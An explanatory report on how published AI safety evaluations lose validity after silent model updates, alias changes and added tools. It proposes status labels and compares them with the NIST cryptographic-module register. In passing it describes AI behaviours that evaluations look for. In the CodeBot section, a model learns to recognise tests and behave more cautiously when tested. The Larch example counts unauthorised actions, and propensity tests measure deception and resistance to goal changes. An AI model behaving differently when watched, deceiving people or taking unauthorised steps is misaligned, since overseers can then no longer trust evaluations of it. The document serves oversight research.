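# Status labels and expiry of AI safety evaluations after model updates

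## Safety evaluations and the ways deployed models change

A safety evaluation is a set of tests of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, tends to do or refuses to do. Developers, governments and customers use the results to judge the model's risks. Each evaluation covers one version of the model under stated conditions, such as the instructions it received and the software tools it could use. But developers commonly change a product after release while keeping its name, so a published result may no longer apply to the product on sale.

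This report concerns general-purpose models, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks with software. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the developer has frozen the weights, the model learns nothing from its users, so a government institute can test a fixed object. On this account, the result holds until the next update, when the evaluators start again. This works well enough for weights, but a deployed product includes more than weights, and much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an update.

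### What an evaluation tests

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety policy: with the right tools and access, it can discover unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The condition about tools and access is part of the result, because a model's score depends on the software it may use, the computing time it gets and the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance (elicitation).

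A model may be able to do something but rarely do it, so evaluators also measure tendencies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, calls these "propensities" and gives examples such as inventing information, deceiving people and resisting changes to the model's goals. Evaluators often run a model through a simulated situation many times and count what it does. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* gives such a count for two models from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, against roughly 80% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. Even so, a gap of about 50 percentage points between successive versions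 is a good reason not to apply one version's result to the next.

Safeguards are meant to keep users from capabilities that the developer does not want to provide. They include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and limiting who gets access. Testers attack these safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as a search for weaknesses in which a group of evaluators adapts its attacks to the system, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks. Red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model has, so a team's failure to find weaknesses does not show that the risk is low.

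One evaluation often covers several configurations of a model. Under the Code, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not mask the model's capabilities, and they should also test how well the safeguards resist attack. A capability score may therefore come from a version that customers never use, and a refusal rate from the same model with all its filters on. A later change to the product can invalidate one of these results without affecting the other.

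### Who runs the tests and where the results appear

Developers do much of the testing themselves, and outside organisations add to it. When Anthropic assessed how far Claude Fable 5.1 could automate AI research, it rated the risk as low and cited consistent findings from METR, an independent evaluation group. Some governments also have testing institutes, but an institute that tests one version of a model may not test the next. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 but, according to eWeek, did not get Mythos 5.1 before release.

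Thorough testing also takes time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods. Google's change log for its Gemini models shows that the company released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and had replaced it by 8 October. Four working weeks of testing would take up half of that model's eight weeks as a current product.

Most outsiders learn a model's safety test results from its system card, which the developer publishes at release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes system cards as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy their systems. They can run to hundreds of pages, and some change after publication. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated change log in the card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released on 3 September. On 22 September the company noted that it had updated some of its alignment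 evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends) and added the model's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on the same model.

Companies that have signed the Code also write a Model Report, which assesses the model's risks for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most advanced models. It covers the test results and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Companies send the AI Office the full text, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

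### Versions, aliases and product families

Readers can only tell what a result applies to if they know what the name on the report refers to. A version, or snapshot, is one fixed state of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different versions over time. A product family is a line of related models that share a brand, such as "Claude Sonnet" or "GPT-5".

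The names of fixed model versions and aliases can look almost identical. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a fixed version from September 2025, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates one generation later, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version even though its name has the same form as the earlier alias. The company releases any updated model under a new name.

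Google Cloud's *Model versions* defines an auto-updated alias as one that always points to the latest stable model. In the separate Gemini interface for developers, Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to one model on 21 January 2026 and to another on 19 May. A name with a version number can also start pointing to a different model. Since 8 October, requests for gemini-3.7-flash have gone automatically to gemini-3.8-flash.

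The Code uses "version" more broadly than the providers do. Under the Code, versions of one model may differ in their training, the tools they can access, or their safeguards. A model that gains a new tool therefore becomes a new version, though it may remain the same entry in a provider's list of names.

### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release into three layers: the model, the surrounding system and the surface through which people reach it.

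At the model layer, the weights change. The developer may train the model further, which can alter its manner as well as its skills. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. A provider may also quantise a model, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision so that it runs faster and costs less. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The hosting company Together AI names the compact format in which it serves the model, while Groq, another host, serves it under the same name without disclosing the precision. Groq's customers cannot tell from that name whether a test at a known precision covers the version they are using.

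The system layer is everything the provider adds around the model's weights, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), the filters, the tools, and the routing software that decides which model answers a request. Google released gemini-3-pro-preview on 18 November 2025, and on 29 January 2026 it added support for a tool that lets the model operate a computer. The model's name stayed the same, but developers could now build products in which it acted on a screen as well as producing text. Anyone relying on a November evaluation would have had to check whether the testers had tried the model with such a tool.

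Filters and routing can also turn one model into two products, or put two models behind one product. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on those models' system card, describes the two as the same model, with classifiers (automatic filters) added to Fable. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, about the previous generation, that a wide range of biology questions to Fable 5 went to an older model, Opus 4.8. The biology results for Fable 5's own weights don't apply to the answers users got to those questions.

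At the surface layer, the same model behaves differently depending on how people reach it. Most consumers use a chat product, while companies that build their own software connect through a programming interface, or API. In June 2026 Anthropic reported safety shortcomings in its new models that it had largely dealt with by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product. It planned to address them in the training of future models. Companies that use the API write their own system prompts, so they did not automatically get the fix. The layers overlap in this case because a change to the system created a difference between surfaces.

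A deployed model's behaviour can change even when its version name stays the same. Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind a name constant, but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) can change, and that these changes occasionally alter behaviour. The company calls the differences minor, but that is its own estimate, and a small average difference could still matter if it fell on the dangerous requests that a safety test is about.

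Some of these changes are silent updates, meaning they affect a deployed system's behaviour and the provider has not publicly tied them to a named version and date. An update of any size can be silent. When Google moved gemini-flash-latest to a new model in May, it replaced everything behind the alias, but the update was not silent because Google published the date and the new version. An unannounced adjustment to a safety filter is silent even if it leaves the weights unchanged or makes the product safer. Abraham and Bucknall, who also scored nine developers on what they disclose about such changes, think silent updates are harmful because outsiders can no longer connect a published evaluation to the system in use.

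### One model through a year

An invented model shows how quickly such changes add up. Suppose a developer offers a model named Larch as a chat product and through a programming interface. In January it freezes a version, larch-0110, and points the alias "larch" to it. The developer tests that version and publishes a report with three results:

- With its safeguards removed, Larch answers 31% of a set of expert questions on dangerous viruses correctly. The developer's threshold for concern is 50%.
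- In 500 simulated office tasks, it takes a step that nobody authorised in 10, or 2%.
- With the chat product's instructions and filters in place, it refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests.

In none of these tests could Larch use the web.

In March the developer decides that Larch refuses too many harmless medical questions. It rewrites the instructions in the chat product to make the model more forthcoming and does not announce the new wording. API customers, who write their own instructions, notice no change. It is unclear whether the score on viruses still holds, given that the weights are the same, or whether the refusal rate does, given that the developer measured it with instructions it no longer uses. If readers can rely on one figure but have to doubt the other, it is also unclear what anyone can say about the report as a whole.

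In May the developer trains Larch further on programming tasks and user ratings. It releases the new version as larch-0512, switches the alias and the chat product to it, and mentions better coding in a release note. It does not repeat the January tests. Customers who requested larch-0110 by its full name keep the old version. The developer did not intend to teach the model about viruses or change how it behaves in an office. Is that enough reason to assume the 31% and 2% results apply to the new weights? And do the January results still apply for customers using larch-0110?

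In July the developer gives the chat product web access and announces the change. Larch can now look up what it does not know, but it also reads strangers' pages, some of which may contain instructions planted to mislead it. In the January tests, it answered the questions on viruses from memory and did its office work without internet access. It is unclear how well those two results apply to a model that can search.

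In August, a hospital considering buying Larch for its staff finds the January report on the developer's website, under the heading "Larch". Every figure was accurate when the developer published it, and the page has no note about anything that has happened since. The hospital could learn of the May and July changes from the developer's announcements, but it has no way of knowing about the March change. What should the developer, or anyone else, tell someone who reads the January report in August?

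## Current, stale, expired and unassessed: what each label means

To put an honest notice on the January report, Larch's developer would have to establish whether any evidence exists for the version people now use and, if so, whether that evidence is still good. The first question is about a version of a model and the second is about an evaluation, but they are easy to confuse because a single update often changes both answers.

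In May the developer made the name "Larch" point to larch-0512 without testing that version, so larch-0512 is unassessed. The January report's figures are still accurate for larch-0110, which some customers still request by its full name, but the report is stale as a description of the product called Larch. "Stale" is a better label than "invalid", which would deprive those customers of good evidence, or "valid", which would mislead everyone else.

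The AI field has no standard vocabulary for these distinctions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that gathers more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. Its one status field records whether a model or benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version. Developers fill it in voluntarily, and the site omits it when they don't. No field records whether a particular result still applies to the product on sale. The definitions in this table are therefore working definitions that no standards body has adopted.

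| Label | What it describes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Current | An evaluation | It covers the served version, and nothing since has given reason to doubt it. |
| Stale | An evaluation | A later change in the system, its use or outside knowledge gives reason to doubt it. |
| Expired | An evaluation | Its preset date or interval has passed, whether or not anything changed. |
| Withdrawn | An evaluation | Its authors have retracted it because it was wrong or its basis failed. |
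| Unassessed | A version | No evaluation covers it, either directly or through shown equivalence. |
| Undetermined | The match between the two | Outsiders cannot tell whether the served version is the tested one. |

Equivalence is the claim that a new version is no riskier than an assessed one, so the earlier evaluation may be used instead of a new test.

A stale result may still be right. If somebody reran the virus questions on larch-0512, it might score 31% again. But if the developer withdrew the result because its scoring program had marked correct answers as wrong, the 31% would never have been true of any version. "Unassessed" means that nobody has evaluated the version or shown why an earlier evaluation should count, not that the version is dangerous.

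Separate labels are useful because each calls for different work. An unassessed version needs testing, while a stale evaluation may need only the affected tests rerun. An expired evaluation needs someone to check whether anything has changed. When the status is undetermined, more outside testing does not help much until the provider discloses what it is serving.

### Choosing a label

The procedure works on one result at a time, since a change can spoil a refusal rate and leave a capability score intact. If the authors have withdrawn the result, there is nothing more to decide. Otherwise there are six questions, in this order:

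1. Can the person asking tell whether the served version is the tested one? If not, the status is undetermined, and the procedure stops.
2. Does the served version differ from the tested one, in its weights or in anything around them? If not, go to question 5.
3. Is the difference a material change, meaning one large enough under the applicable rule to require a new or updated assessment? If not, go to question 5.
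4. Has anyone shown that the served version is equivalent to the tested one? If not, the served version is unassessed, the evaluation is stale as a description of the product, and the procedure stops.
5. Has a preset date or interval passed? If so, the evaluation is expired. Go on to question 6 either way.
6. Has anything changed in how people use the system, or in what the outside world knows, that gives reason to doubt the result? If so, the evaluation is stale. If the answers to questions 5 and 6 are both no, it is current.

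An evaluation can be both expired and stale. Identity comes first because the later questions can't be answered without it. Identity depends on whether a name keeps referring to the same system, which specialists call referential stability.

Most disputes will be about the third question. Providers adjust their products constantly, and if every adjustment counted, every product would be unassessed nearly all the time and buyers would learn to ignore the label. But a developer that decides for itself which changes are material can avoid the label altogether. Which changes count depends on the rule being applied. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, for instance, must update a Model Report when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined the report's case for accepting the risks.

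The fourth question puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equivalence. Larch's developer did not intend the May training to affect biology or office work, but that does not show that it had no effect. Larch-0512 stays unassessed until someone produces evidence of equivalence.

### Larch in April and August

Suppose the hospital had looked at Larch in April, after the unannounced change to the chat product's instructions. The score on viruses was still current, because the developer had measured it with the safeguards removed and the weights were the same. The refusal rate depended on the old instructions, and the hospital could not tell whether they were still in use, so for the hospital that result was undetermined. The developer knew about the rewrite, so it should have called the new configuration unassessed for refusals.

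Even in February, before the change, the hospital could not have known whether the instructions were still the same. Unless a provider publishes its instructions or promises to announce changes to them, outsiders see the same name and no announcement whether or not the instructions have changed. "Undetermined" is therefore often the right label from the first day for a result that depends on undisclosed parts of a product.

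By August the hospital can tell more because the developer has announced the new weights and web access. The table shows the status of each January result for two groups of users.

| January result | larch-0110 through the API, without web access | Larch chat product |
|---|---|---|
| 31% on virus questions | Current | Result stale, served version unassessed |
| Unauthorised step in 2% of office tasks | Current | Result stale, served version unassessed |
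| 96 of 100 harmful requests refused | Never covered | Result stale, served version unassessed |

The refusal test did not cover API customers because the developer ran it with the chat product's instructions and filters. If the developer's policy had set a six-month evaluation interval, the two "current" entries would now be labeled "expired", even though larch-0110 had not changed.

A useful notice on the report could simply state that the developer tested larch-0110 in January without web access, that the chat product now runs larch-0512 with web access, and that nobody has tested that combination.

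### Rollbacks, tighter filters and new attacks

In a rollback, the provider returns to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An evaluation of the earlier version can then become current again without new tests, but only if the rest of the system goes back too. If Larch's developer restored larch-0110 in September but kept the web access, it would be serving a combination that it had never tested. An evaluation that expired while its version was out of service remains expired after a rollback, and attacks discovered in the meantime still count.

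A tightened filter presumably makes a product safer, but the old refusal rate no longer describes it. If Larch's developer blocks more questions about viruses, the figure of 96 in 100 is stale even if the true figure is now 99. The label "stale" means that the evidence is out of date, whether the risk has risen or fallen. Equivalence should be easy to show here, because the developer can resend the same 100 requests, along with some harmless ones, and check that the filter has not opened a new gap or begun passing questions to a weaker model. The capability score is unaffected because it was measured without safeguards.

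A newly discovered attack can make an evaluation stale even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose researchers publish a way of wording requests that gets past most models' refusals. Larch still refuses 96 of the original 100 requests, so the measurement stands, but the conclusion readers drew from it, that Larch is hard to misuse, is now doubtful. A developer that monitors only its own changes will miss this, so the sixth question has to be asked even when the second has revealed no difference.

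### Models that keep learning

The procedure assumes that a version stays unchanged long enough for someone to test it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while it serves users. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The memory features of today's chatbots, by contrast, store notes without changing the weights. A provider can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

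CodeBot might learn attack methods from security researchers who use it for legitimate work. It might also learn that people who argue with a refusal usually have a good reason, and gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it. This learning alters the same weights that hold its safety training. It could even learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

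For such a model, the answer to the second question is always yes. On a strict reading, CodeBot is unassessed from the first correction onward, so the label no longer distinguishes trivial changes from dangerous ones. The Initiative suggests several responses. One is a drift bound, which limits how far the deployed model may move from its evaluated state before new tests start automatically. This would give the third and fourth questions a measurable answer. The Initiative also suggests that evaluators report a validity horizon, the period for which they expect a result to hold. This would give a date for the fifth question.

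Both depend on a measure of distance that tracks risk, which is difficult to find. A model could change very little on average and still stop refusing a request that matters. Testing more often doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that learns from its users may also learn from being tested. The Initiative hopes researchers will eventually be able to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, but it acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet. In January 2026 it described none of its proposals as fully developed, and judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable ("frontier") models.

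### Status depends on the assessor

Anthropic and US bodies had tested Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026, but the UK's AI Security Institute had not received it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that on 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico, the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Neither company responded when ITPro asked for confirmation. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, from the same family as Sol and Luna, before its release.

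On 1 September, a customer who trusts Anthropic's own tests could correctly call Mythos 5.1 assessed, while a British ministry that relies on the UK institute could correctly call it unassessed. The label should therefore include the assessor's name and a date. For example, "unassessed by the UK institute at release" remains accurate if the institute tests the model the following month.

The institute's evaluation of Mythos 5 could carry over to Mythos 5.1 only if someone showed that the newer model was no riskier. Its lower rate of harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations is some evidence of this, but that evidence comes from one kind of test and from the company whose claims the institute exists to check. An assessor that accepts the developer's evidence of equivalence gives up some of its independence and should record that it did so.

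### The register of cryptographic modules

The most developed public precedent for such labels is the register of cryptographic modules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps jointly with Canada. These modules are the hardware or software components that encrypt data and handle keys. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test its module against a standard called FIPS 140. Officials from both countries review the laboratory's report and issue a validation certificate if the module passes. The certificate lists the version and operating environment tested. US federal agencies that need encryption must use a validated module. NIST regards data encrypted with any other module as unprotected plain text, a stricter rule for unassessed products than most fields have.

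A certificate has one of three statuses. It starts as active, normally for five years. NIST's *Validated Modules* explains the other two:

- Agencies should not put a historical module into a new system. They may still buy it for an existing one, and they decide for themselves whether the risk of continuing to use it is acceptable.
- A revoked validation is no longer valid, and nobody may cite it as proof of compliance.

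NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) lists the grounds for each status. A certificate can become historical because its five years are up, because NIST no longer approves an algorithm that the module uses, or because the module depends on another module that has itself become historical. Officials can revoke a certificate if someone finds a security flaw or false information supplied by the vendor. If a vendor promptly reports a problem and proposes a date for fixing it, officials may leave the certificate active in the meantime.

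"Active" corresponds closely to "current". "Historical" combines "expired" with "stale", which is a weakness because an agency might reasonably keep a module whose validation has expired but want to replace one whose algorithm is no longer recommended. "Revoked" is nearest to "withdrawn", though it also covers cases where the test was sound but someone later found a flaw in the module. The register has no label for "undetermined" and has less need of one, because a buyer can ask the vendor for a signed letter naming the certificate and compare the version with the public entry. If they don't match, the vendor is not offering a validated product.

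The programme's labels also show who assessed a product. A vendor may call its product "compliant" based only on its own belief that it meets the standard, but "validated" requires the laboratory test and the official review. A similar scheme for AI would use separate labels for testing by the developer and testing by an outside institute.

How long a certificate lasts depends partly on how closely officials checked the evidence. To shorten its queue, the programme began issuing interim validations, relying more on the laboratory and less on its own review. These last two years instead of five. A vendor can convert an interim validation into a normal one by making a further submission. A vendor can also restart the five-year term of an unchanged module by having a laboratory check the module against current requirements.

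The register has rules that cover the third and fourth questions when a module changes. If a change does not affect security, the laboratory verifies that independently, repeats the relevant tests and submits the results, and the programme updates the module's existing entry. If it does affect security, the vendor may use a shorter procedure if the change stays under 30% in each of several categories. For example, altering two of a module's ten approved security services is a 20% change. Anything larger counts as a new module and needs full testing. These percentages can be calculated because a module has a list of services to count, which a language model lacks. A developer who reported that 5% of a model's weights had changed would have revealed little about its refusals.

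Modules can also lose active status when only the rules have changed. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US agencies, describes one such case in *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022). On 1 July 2022, NIST moved many modules to the historical list because of new requirements for how two parties agree on a secret key. NIST had announced the change in 2017 and published the requirements in April 2018.

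A larger move followed in 2026. NIST had set 21 September as the date when all remaining certificates under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, would become historical, even if their five-year terms had not ended. NIST's active list from early December shows that this happened. It contained 771 certificates, none dated before 7 December 2022, although the five-year term alone would have kept certificates from as far back as December 2021. Of the 152 certificates numbered 4403 to 4554, which date from the first seven months of 2023, only one is still active.

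Not all the replacements were ready. According to FedRAMP, 285 modules were under review for the newer standard, FIPS 140-3, in July 2026, and 234 more were in laboratory testing. FedRAMP said that a cloud provider whose new module was still waiting for a certificate had to decide for itself whether to switch to a different module that already had one, keep its historical module, or start using the new one before it was certified. If the provider chose either of the last two options, it had to record the choice as an open vulnerability.

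The main argument against fixed expiry is that when testers fall behind, "historical" can reflect the length of the queue more than the quality of the module. In its favour, vendors had years of notice, and many would have had little reason to retest without a date. The change to "historical" was also bearable because agencies did not have to remove the old modules from working systems immediately.

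### When a security patch costs a module its status

A FIPS validation certificate covers only the tested code, so a vendor that fixes a security hole creates an unvalidated version. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) confirms that the original version keeps its validation while the patched one has none. An agency that followed the labels alone would keep using the vulnerable version. NIST strongly recommends patching anyway, but leaves the decision to each agency because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

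The first remedy was a faster review for modules that a vendor changes only to fix a published vulnerability. A laboratory can test the fix, and once the fixed version is validated, the programme may remove the vulnerable version from the certificate, which amounts to revoking that version's validation. This shortens the period in which the labels are misleading but does not eliminate it.

FedRAMP (2025) went further in a January policy. It distinguishes an "update stream", which delivers the newest patches whether or not anyone has validated them, from a "validated module stream", which delivers only validated code. When a provider cannot have both, FedRAMP generally prefers the patched but unvalidated version. It allows exceptions, such as when the provider has already blocked the vulnerability by other means. Providers on the update stream must keep proof that each new major version went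 to the validation programme within six months of release. They must also report which versions they use, and may not describe their modules with vague terms such as "FIPS compliant".

Other efforts reduce the reliance on certificates or the time needed to get them. FedRAMP's *Using Cryptographic Modules*, written for a newer pilot scheme, in some cases no longer explicitly requires a validated module or update stream. *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*, from the testing laboratory atsec, reports that NIST is trying to automate parts of the validation process.

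AI developers could easily run into the same problem. Suppose Larch's developer learns of a new attack and changes a filter to stop it. The repaired product is unassessed for refusals, while the vulnerable configuration still has a published result. If a hospital's purchasing rules accepted only products with a current evaluation, the developer would have a reason to delay the repair. It would be better to let the developer deploy the repair at once, label it unassessed and set a deadline for the tests. FedRAMP's six months would be too long for much of the AI market, though, because providers may replace a model well before then.

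### Putting dates on claims

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) proposes attaching a status to each claim, rather than to a certificate as cryptographers do. Carlo Iacono, of Charles Sturt University, examined 40 research papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026 that tested AI models. When each was published, the newest model it named was typically 281 days old. Thirty-five of the 40 tested at least one model family that already had a public successor. Only seven identified a model precisely enough to establish which version was tested, and three clearly repeated some of their tests on a newer model.

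Iacono distinguishes a model's age from what he calls claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion still has adequate support after models, tools or surrounding systems change. An old study can still be the best evidence about the system it tested. A claim that no model can do some task may become false at the next release, while a finding about how far students trust chatbots could hold for years. Claims about deployed behaviour, such as refusals, are sensitive to any change in the product, and Larch's 96 in 100 is one of these claims.

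He recommends six practices:

- Authors should state what kind of claim they are making and how up to date it needs to be.
- They should record the exact model, settings, tools and dates.
- When a journal accepts the paper, they should add a note on releases and system changes since the tests.
- For claims that are both important and likely to change, they should choose a small set of cases in advance to run on a successor model. Iacono calls this a sentinel bridge.
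- They should keep the original analysis intact and publish any update as a dated addition.
- They should name the events or the date that will trigger a review, and write in the past tense about a specific version.

Under the last rule, "Larch refuses 96% of harmful requests" would become "larch-0110, tested in January with the chat product's instructions and filters, refused 96 of 100 harmful requests". The reworded claim will still be true in August. Iacono applied the rules to his own paper, which he produced in two days with the help of an OpenAI model. The paper is due for review by 17 July 2027, or sooner if he expands the sample or new evidence changes the framework.

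The framework especially suits safety evaluations because it updates individual claims rather than whole documents, and January's three results on Larch went out of date at different rates. His triggers need some care, though, because they include the release of a major successor in the same family. A new model does not by itself cast doubt on a safety result for an old version that customers still use. It makes the result stale only as a description of the family or of an alias that now points to a different model.

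Iacono acknowledges that he has tested little. He chose the 40 papers to cover a wide range of subjects, so their figures are not estimates for the whole field, and nobody else independently coded them. The "half-lives" in the title are a metaphor, and he does not estimate how fast evidence decays. He has not validated the framework as an expiry schedule or checked whether it leads to better decisions. It is also unknown whether different reviewers would classify the same claim the same way, which releases should trigger a review, and whether a small sentinel test predicts the result of a full rerun.

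## Which version an evaluation describes

Iacono's advice to name a specific version helps only if the name keeps referring to the same thing. A hospital that reads "larch-0110 refused 96 of 100 harmful requests" still has to find out whether its staff would use larch-0110 with the same instructions and filters. If it cannot find out, it cannot justify calling the result current or stale.

Conventional software usually makes that comparison easy. A public security notice lists the affected versions of a program. An auditor who examines a device's built-in software can record its hash, a short string computed from the software's files that changes if anyone alters them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that AI evaluators refer to systems by name as if hosted models had the same means of identifying versions. They give the example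 of Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators in several jurisdictions took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis start with a set *I* of identifiers, such as model names, and a set *S* of system configurations. A configuration includes anything that may materially affect the tested behaviour, from the weights to the filters and the routing. They then define three terms:

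- A resolution is a mapping *r*: *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}. It takes an identifier *i* to a configuration *r*(*i*), or to ⊥ if there is none to recover. In words, it is the procedure that leads from a name to a particular system.
- A resolution is stable for *i* over a context *C*, written stable(*r*, *i*, *C*), if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every observation *c* in *C*. The context can be a period, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. In words, everyone in that context who uses the name reaches the same system.
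- A claim about the system called *i* is bound in *C* if stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥. Otherwise the claim is unbound, meaning that later readers have no reliable way to get from the name back to the system that was tested.

The condition *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥ is there because a name that never leads anywhere would otherwise count as perfectly stable.

The same name can be stable in one context and unstable in another. From January to April, the alias "larch" pointed API customers to larch-0110, so a claim about "larch" was bound for them over those months, provided nothing else in the service changed. The same claim is unbound over January to August, because the developer moved the alias in May.

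An unbound claim may still be true of the system that the evaluators tested. Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim into two assertions: that some configuration had the stated property, and that people who use the name now reach that configuration. When the second is false, repeating the test is much less useful, because someone who gets a different result cannot tell whether the first evaluators made a mistake, the two methods differed or the system changed.

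People can disagree about whether a resolution is unstable, because the definitions count it as unstable only if one name leads to *materially* different configurations. An identifier that reflects every difference does not show which differences are material.

### OpenAI's system fingerprint

The most detailed identifier Ristea and Mavroudis found was OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, a string its API returns with an answer. In its documentation, OpenAI says the string identifies the configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed.

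Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings, 11,600 for each of six model names. For each measurement, they sent 100 identical requests with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. They sent all the requests from one US account at a stable internet address. Only the time varied, so any differences between the strings had to come from OpenAI.

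| Model name requested (steadiest first) | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the six model names include dates and are supposed to refer to fixed snapshots. Even the most stable of them returned 37 different fingerprints in two months. An evaluator who recorded the fingerprint in March could not have used it in May to confirm that the system was the same.

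The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of those seen for that snapshot. This fits OpenAI's documentation of which snapshot the alias pointed to. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other model name. Fingerprints may therefore help an outsider work out which snapshot an alias uses, but not whether that snapshot has stayed the same.

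The study is weaker evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI does not explain publicly what the fingerprint encodes, and a change of server software or hardware might alter it without noticeably affecting the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis report the fingerprints but no matching test of behaviour. They have good grounds for ruling out the fingerprint as a stable reference, but their data do not show that a dated snapshot behaves differently from one week to the next. OpenAI has also marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

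### What providers let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall looked more broadly at what outsiders can learn about a served model. Their scorecard covers nine developers with their own APIs and seven companies that host other developers' models. It has 29 questions for developers and four more for hosts. The developer questions cover topics such as version names, change logs, retirement and safety evaluations. One rater answered all the questions from public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently.

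The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Because the totals include such things as notice periods for retirement, the individual answers are more useful here:

- All nine developers put version numbers or dates in their model names, and five document a way to pin an exact version.
- Two publish which snapshot each of their aliases points to.
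- Seven publish safety results as numbers.
- One, Anthropic, names a pinned version that customers can call as the version it tested.
- Of the seven that run both a chatbot and an API, none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.
- None gives outsiders a way to match the model that answers an API request to the evaluation of that model.

Even Anthropic meets the fourth of these only in part. Some dangerous-capability figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, some of which had no safeguards. This is a cautious way to report a capability, but it means the figures don't all describe the released version.

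A zero on the scorecard means that public evidence is missing, though the developer may have excellent internal records of what it tested. Only one person rated the developers, so some borderline scores could easily have come out differently, and Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. The finding that no developer offers a match between service and evaluation is firmer than the totals, because Abraham and Bucknall tried to disprove each such zero by searching for counterexamples. They also propose triggers that would oblige providers to disclose changes or repeat evaluations.

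### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

OpenAI documented GPT-5 more thoroughly than most developers document their models, but its system card does not specify which dated snapshot produced the safety scores. The forty-page card reports scores for several variants under names such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while API customers call a snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, outsiders cannot resolve "gpt-5-thinking" to a particular configuration.

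OpenAI's terms may prevent an auditor from closing the gap by repeating the tests on the dated snapshot. The terms restrict using the service to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think such language could extend to benchmarking. They found such restrictions, or explicit limits on benchmarking, at six of the nine developers. The auditor also could not tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies was in force for the system OpenAI tested, because the policies apply to the whole service.

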